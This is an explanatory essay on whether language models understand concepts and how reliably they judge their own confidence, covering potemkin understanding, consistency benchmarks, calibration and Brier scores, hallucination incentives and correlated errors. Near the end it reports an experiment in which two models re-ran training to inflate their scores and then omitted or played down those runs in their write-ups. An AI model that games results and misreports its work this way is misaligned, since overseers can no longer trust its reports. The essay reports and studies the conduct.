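Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a language model can define a concept correctly without understanding it, even though people usually take a correct definition as a sign of understanding. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to complete a verse in that scheme, but recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were supposedly only facades.

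In one study, seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to say whether something was an example of it, produce an example, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

The published failure rates are 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The models got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, but guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean no better than chance. They doubled only this rate, so the models did fail 40% of the time on the other two tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, mistakenly halves all three rates on the grounds that the doubling inflates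 the results.

The post's stronger objection is to the paper's central assumption that a person who can define a concept can also apply it. Students memorise definitions they can't use, and the researchers didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students likewise accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but broke it when they judged Linda. So people, like models, can state a concept and fail to apply it, though people who can explain ABAB rhyme rarely fail to recognise or produce it.

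Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a correct definition is too little evidence that a model can apply a concept. When they looked only at concepts that a model had both defined correctly and applied correctly to several examples, its performance on further examples was only modestly better.

In another test, models produced an example of a concept, or something that was not an example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. But in a related test, where models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. One model in this test correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers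 were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

All these models are now old, but the gap has not disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models that correctly identify what a person knows can also predict and judge what that person does. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper can't know the crisps in a sealed packet are mouldy, then predict that she will complain about them instead of paying. On one set of stories, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 points higher on questions about what a character knew than on questions about the character's actions. On a second set, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third set, one model did better on the questions about actions. Other prompts, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, recovered part of the lost accuracy.

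The gap therefore depends on the task as well as on the model. One likely reason is that definitions appear word for word in the text models learn from, while applying a concept to a new poem or story means working with something they have not seen. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven". As with the Linda problem, the errors could come from interference or from a faulty grasp of the concept. GPT-4o recognized that its verse didn't rhyme, which suggests that it had some grasp of rhyme but failed to use it.

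### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues measured how often models get simple things wrong. In one of their questions, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers wrote several variants of each original question, changing details such as names and layout but not the kind of task. Four people tried each original, usually taking a minute or two, and the researchers kept it and its variants only if at least three of them got it right. They also removed ambiguous and faulty questions, which left 136 families, each with an original and three variants, or 544 questions in all.

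Each model answered every question six times. The first column of the table gives the share of single answers that were right. The second gives the average chance that a model would answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times in a row.

| Model, with a high level of reasoning | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
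| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The second score averages 86% because a single mistake in 16 tries counts as failure. How far it falls below the first score depends on how the mistakes are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of its answers wrong. If these mistakes were random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). If it instead always failed the same 12 questions (2.2% of 544) and got everything else right, it would fail at most 12 of the 136 families and score at least 91%. Its actual score of 92.4% shows that it makes nearly all its mistakes on the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

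The second score is closer to what philosophers mean by reliability, because one way to apply Chudnoff's safety test is to repeat a question and vary details that shouldn't matter.

A model that fails a family usually gets only one of its questions wrong. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but few failed the other three. So a missing concept doesn't explain most of the failures. Like Sosa's archer, who can aim well and still miss, a model can have the concept and still answer a question wrong.

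About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in perceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Written reasoning can do little to correct these errors, because it starts from what the model misperceived. When Gemini 4 Carbon did much less reasoning, its score for getting all 16 tries right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on images. Gemini 3.6 Flash, with no hidden reasoning, got 55.0% of single answers right, but got all 16 tries right in only 8.0% of families.

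These figures don't give an error rate for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, just as the psychologists who wrote the problem about Linda chose questions that had already misled people. Most of the models in the table came out after those used to choose the questions, but they may share the earlier models' weaknesses.

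The 86% also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody asked the people to answer the variants or repeat their answers. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, and all four people were right on only 63% of them. The models had almost no trouble with logical deduction, the hardest category for people, but did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

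### Games without search

Board games show how good a quick judgement can become with enough feedback. A Go program usually judges a position with a neural network, then searches possible continuations to improve on that judgement. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its network was trained to predict the move each search selected and who would win the game.

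AlphaGo Zero's network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. This was close to the 3,144 of an earlier program that used search to beat the European champion. With search, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to play chess. They had Stockfish, a strong chess program, evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave them about 15 billion examples. The network chose its moves without search and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was several hundred points lower.

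Chess and Go meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition almost perfectly, since their rules never change and a program can get feedback on every move. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, just as the definitions of the concepts in the Jordan curve theorem imply that it is true, but someone who has just learned the rules can't deduce the best move in a few moments. The network finds good moves quickly by a process that depends on far more information than the rules, and that is neither deduction nor simply picturing a typical case. If Albert's intuition about curves is reliable in the same way, it is reliable because of his experience and not because of his understanding alone.

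Feedback also has to cover the positions in which someone will rely on the judgement. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, mostly by getting it to surround a group of stones and then encircling KataGo's own stones in turn. KataGo treated its ring of stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Such rings hardly ever occur in normal play, so KataGo had learned very little about them from millions of games. Human players also learned the trick and beat KataGo with it.

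## Can a model tell which of its own judgements to trust?

Kahneman and Klein warned that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions are skilled. A language model's confidence is easier to study, because researchers can give the model thousands of questions with known answers and record the confidence it assigns to each answer. If its confidence matched its accuracy, the model would be useful even if it made many mistakes, because users would know which answers to check.

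### Getting a model's confidence

If a question has four options, the probability a model gives to the token "C" can serve as its confidence in option C. Companies often hide these probabilities, so many researchers ask the model to state a percentage instead. The percentage can depend on whether the model gives it before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence stated before any reasoning draws on less information.

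Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The disagreement between the dates suggests that the model was guessing, though any one of them alone could pass for something it had learned.

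### Calculating calibration error

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five of its answers, and four of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two of those are right. Its confidence is 10 percentage points too high for the first five answers (90% against 80%) and 20 points too high for the other five (60% against 40%). The average gap over all ten answers is 15 points, so its calibration error is 0.15. With real data, confidence takes many values, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%. The result depends partly on which bins they choose.

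A low calibration error isn't enough to make confidence useful. The model got six of the ten questions right, so its calibration error would have been zero if it had given 60% confidence every time. But constant confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

Many researchers therefore also use the Brier score. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then average the squared differences between these marks and the model's confidence in each answer, so lower scores are better.

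| Confidence in the first five (4 right) | Confidence in the other five (2 right) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 |

The overconfident model gets a better Brier score than the one that always gives 60% confidence, because it is more confident in the answers that are more often right. But overconfidence still worsens its score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 70% gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while a confidence of 100% gives a worse score of 0.30.

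Writing out its reasoning can make one measure of a model's confidence less reliable and another more reliable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated. For one model on a set of mathematics questions, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. This is possibly because once a model has written an argument for an answer, that answer becomes by far the most probable continuation, even if the argument contains a mistake. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between repeated answers in all 16 comparisons, possibly because a fresh attempt may reason differently and reach a different answer.

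### How well calibrated are current models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage with each answer. Some questions required calculation, or working out where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

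A model that guessed every answer and always gave its confidence as 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The volunteer's score is more impressive than it looks, because the Brier score also rewards getting answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, and the volunteer got 70.5%. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. The volunteer improved on that by much more than the model did. Their similar Brier scores therefore don't mean they were equally good at recognising their own mistakes, though one volunteer is little evidence about people in general.

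Reasoning also helped with confidence, but only up to standard effort. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, where lower is better.

These models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones have been tested on whether they decline to answer when they don't know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions with the help of an AI agent and told the models that it was better not to answer than to be wrong. They define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only partly correctly. In late 2025 the rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4.

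The company behind the test has since updated the questions. The results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (both 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A model can know more than another and still be less trustworthy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly, so it gave more right answers than Carbon but over three times as many wrong ones.

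The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration directly. A model with a high rate may be confident in its wrong answers, or it may have doubts and answer anyway.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why models answer when they don't know. They prove that a model that has only learned to imitate text will make some errors, even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing about a person reveals the date. Models are often well calibrated at this stage, but GPT-4's calibration worsened after further training with rewards.

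They argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any answer with some chance of being right is better than declining.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives no answer to the remaining 30, and the second guesses and gets five of them right by chance. At one point per correct answer, the first scores 70 and the second scores 75, although a quarter of the second model's answers are false. If three points are also deducted for each wrong answer, the second model loses 75 points for its 25 mistakes and scores zero.

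Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include a confidence level, with a penalty for wrong answers that makes answering worthwhile only above that level. For a level of t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper says two, but this is a slip). An answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right then gains 0.75 points and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, for an expected score of zero, the same as declining to answer.

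Some tests now reward caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 5% of its main index of model ability on avoiding hallucination. In another index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) updated in November, a model gains points for confidence when its answer is right and loses points for confidence when its answer is wrong.

Developers who train their models to do well on ordinary tests have a reason to make them guess. But scoring can't fully explain why models hallucinate, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same tests, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%.

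### Training models to report accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), this makes models systematically overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes also asking the model to state its confidence in each answer, and subtracting the Brier score of that confidence from the reward.

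Under this reward, a model that states the true probability q that its answer is right earns q² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, has a perfect Brier score but earns 0, so a model can't exploit the reward this way. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

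In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training of this kind made a model uncertain about wrong answers it had previously been confident in, without making its reasoning less accurate. The researchers conclude from the model's internal calculations that it already contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and that training made its stated confidence reflect that information better.

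However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that even after such training, models state their confidence using only a few different percentages and often give the same ones to right and wrong answers. Its alternative, CREDO, replaces the written number with a separate readout of confidence that training can adjust directly. In mathematics and coding, CREDO gave better accuracy and calibration than the methods it was compared with.

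### Does it help to review an answer?

If a model contains information about its own mistakes, it might be able to correct them by reviewing its answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that reviewing sometimes made their answers worse.

Reviewing its answers can make a model less accurate, because it may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. If it corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 8 of the right ones, it ends up with 78 right answers. A better model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If 95 of its 100 answers are right, spoiling six would leave it worse off even if it corrected all five wrong ones.

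Models that reason before answering can do better on some tasks without any new information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it said 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters by spelling the word out. It does this before it answers, so it isn't reviewing a finished answer.

Extra reasoning works less well when it starts from the same mistake. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, more reasoning did little to help a model that had misperceived an image. Reasoning models aren't always better at judging their own finished work either, as Mancoridis and colleagues found when DeepSeek-R1 graded its own answers.

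### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and we ask it each question five times and take the majority answer. If its mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if the model always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, its five answers will agree, and the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra made nearly all its mistakes in Humanity's First Exam on the same few questions, so asking it again would rarely have revealed those mistakes.

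Copies of one model may share a fault, like thermometers from the same factory. Asking models from different companies would be better, but they often share faults too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%, but the vote often missed the right answer.

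Earlier studies found the same pattern in other subjects. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular one. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

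*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

Disagreement is still useful, as with the three birthdays, because at most one of several conflicting answers can be right. Researchers can also try to provoke it by changing the question. The index that Artificial Analysis updated in November includes a test that reorders the options or negates a yes-or-no question, then measures whether the model's probabilities stay consistent. This can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a false belief that stays the same however the question is worded.

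### Answers that something else can check

A model's confidence matters much less when there is an external check. After OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, nobody needed to know how sure it was, because a computer had checked the proof. Such a check also makes guessing harmless, because a model can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that passes. Software tests are a weaker check, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input.

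Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't check directly, so someone has to judge whether each step follows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. Most were worst calibrated when they gave the highest rating, when people are most likely to rely on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus were exceptions, with calibration errors of 0.008 and 0.05 at that rating.

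Research can be harder to check even when it produces a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

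Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% once Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training and excluded the parts that broke the task's rules. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. For example, if the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

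According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Better calibration alone would not have fixed the problem, because the models' own transcripts already contained the information that the results were unreliable, and the write-ups didn't properly report it.

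Other research has no score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that success in much AI research is hard to verify. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The best models scored 65% on average.

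Philosophical judgements are even harder to check. A model might consistently say, with 95% confidence, that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's story. But nobody could calculate its calibration error for such verdicts without already knowing which are right. Cummins raised the same difficulty about human intuitions.

A model's calibration varies between subjects, so if we measure it in subjects where we know the answers, we can't assume that it is similar in philosophy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenes and words in books, but slightly underconfident about facts it had no way to know.

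Training a model by rewarding accurate confidence has the same limitation, because it also needs known answers. Developers could use philosophers' verdicts as the answers, but the model's confidence would then measure how likely philosophers are to accept a verdict, which may be quite different from how likely it is to be true.
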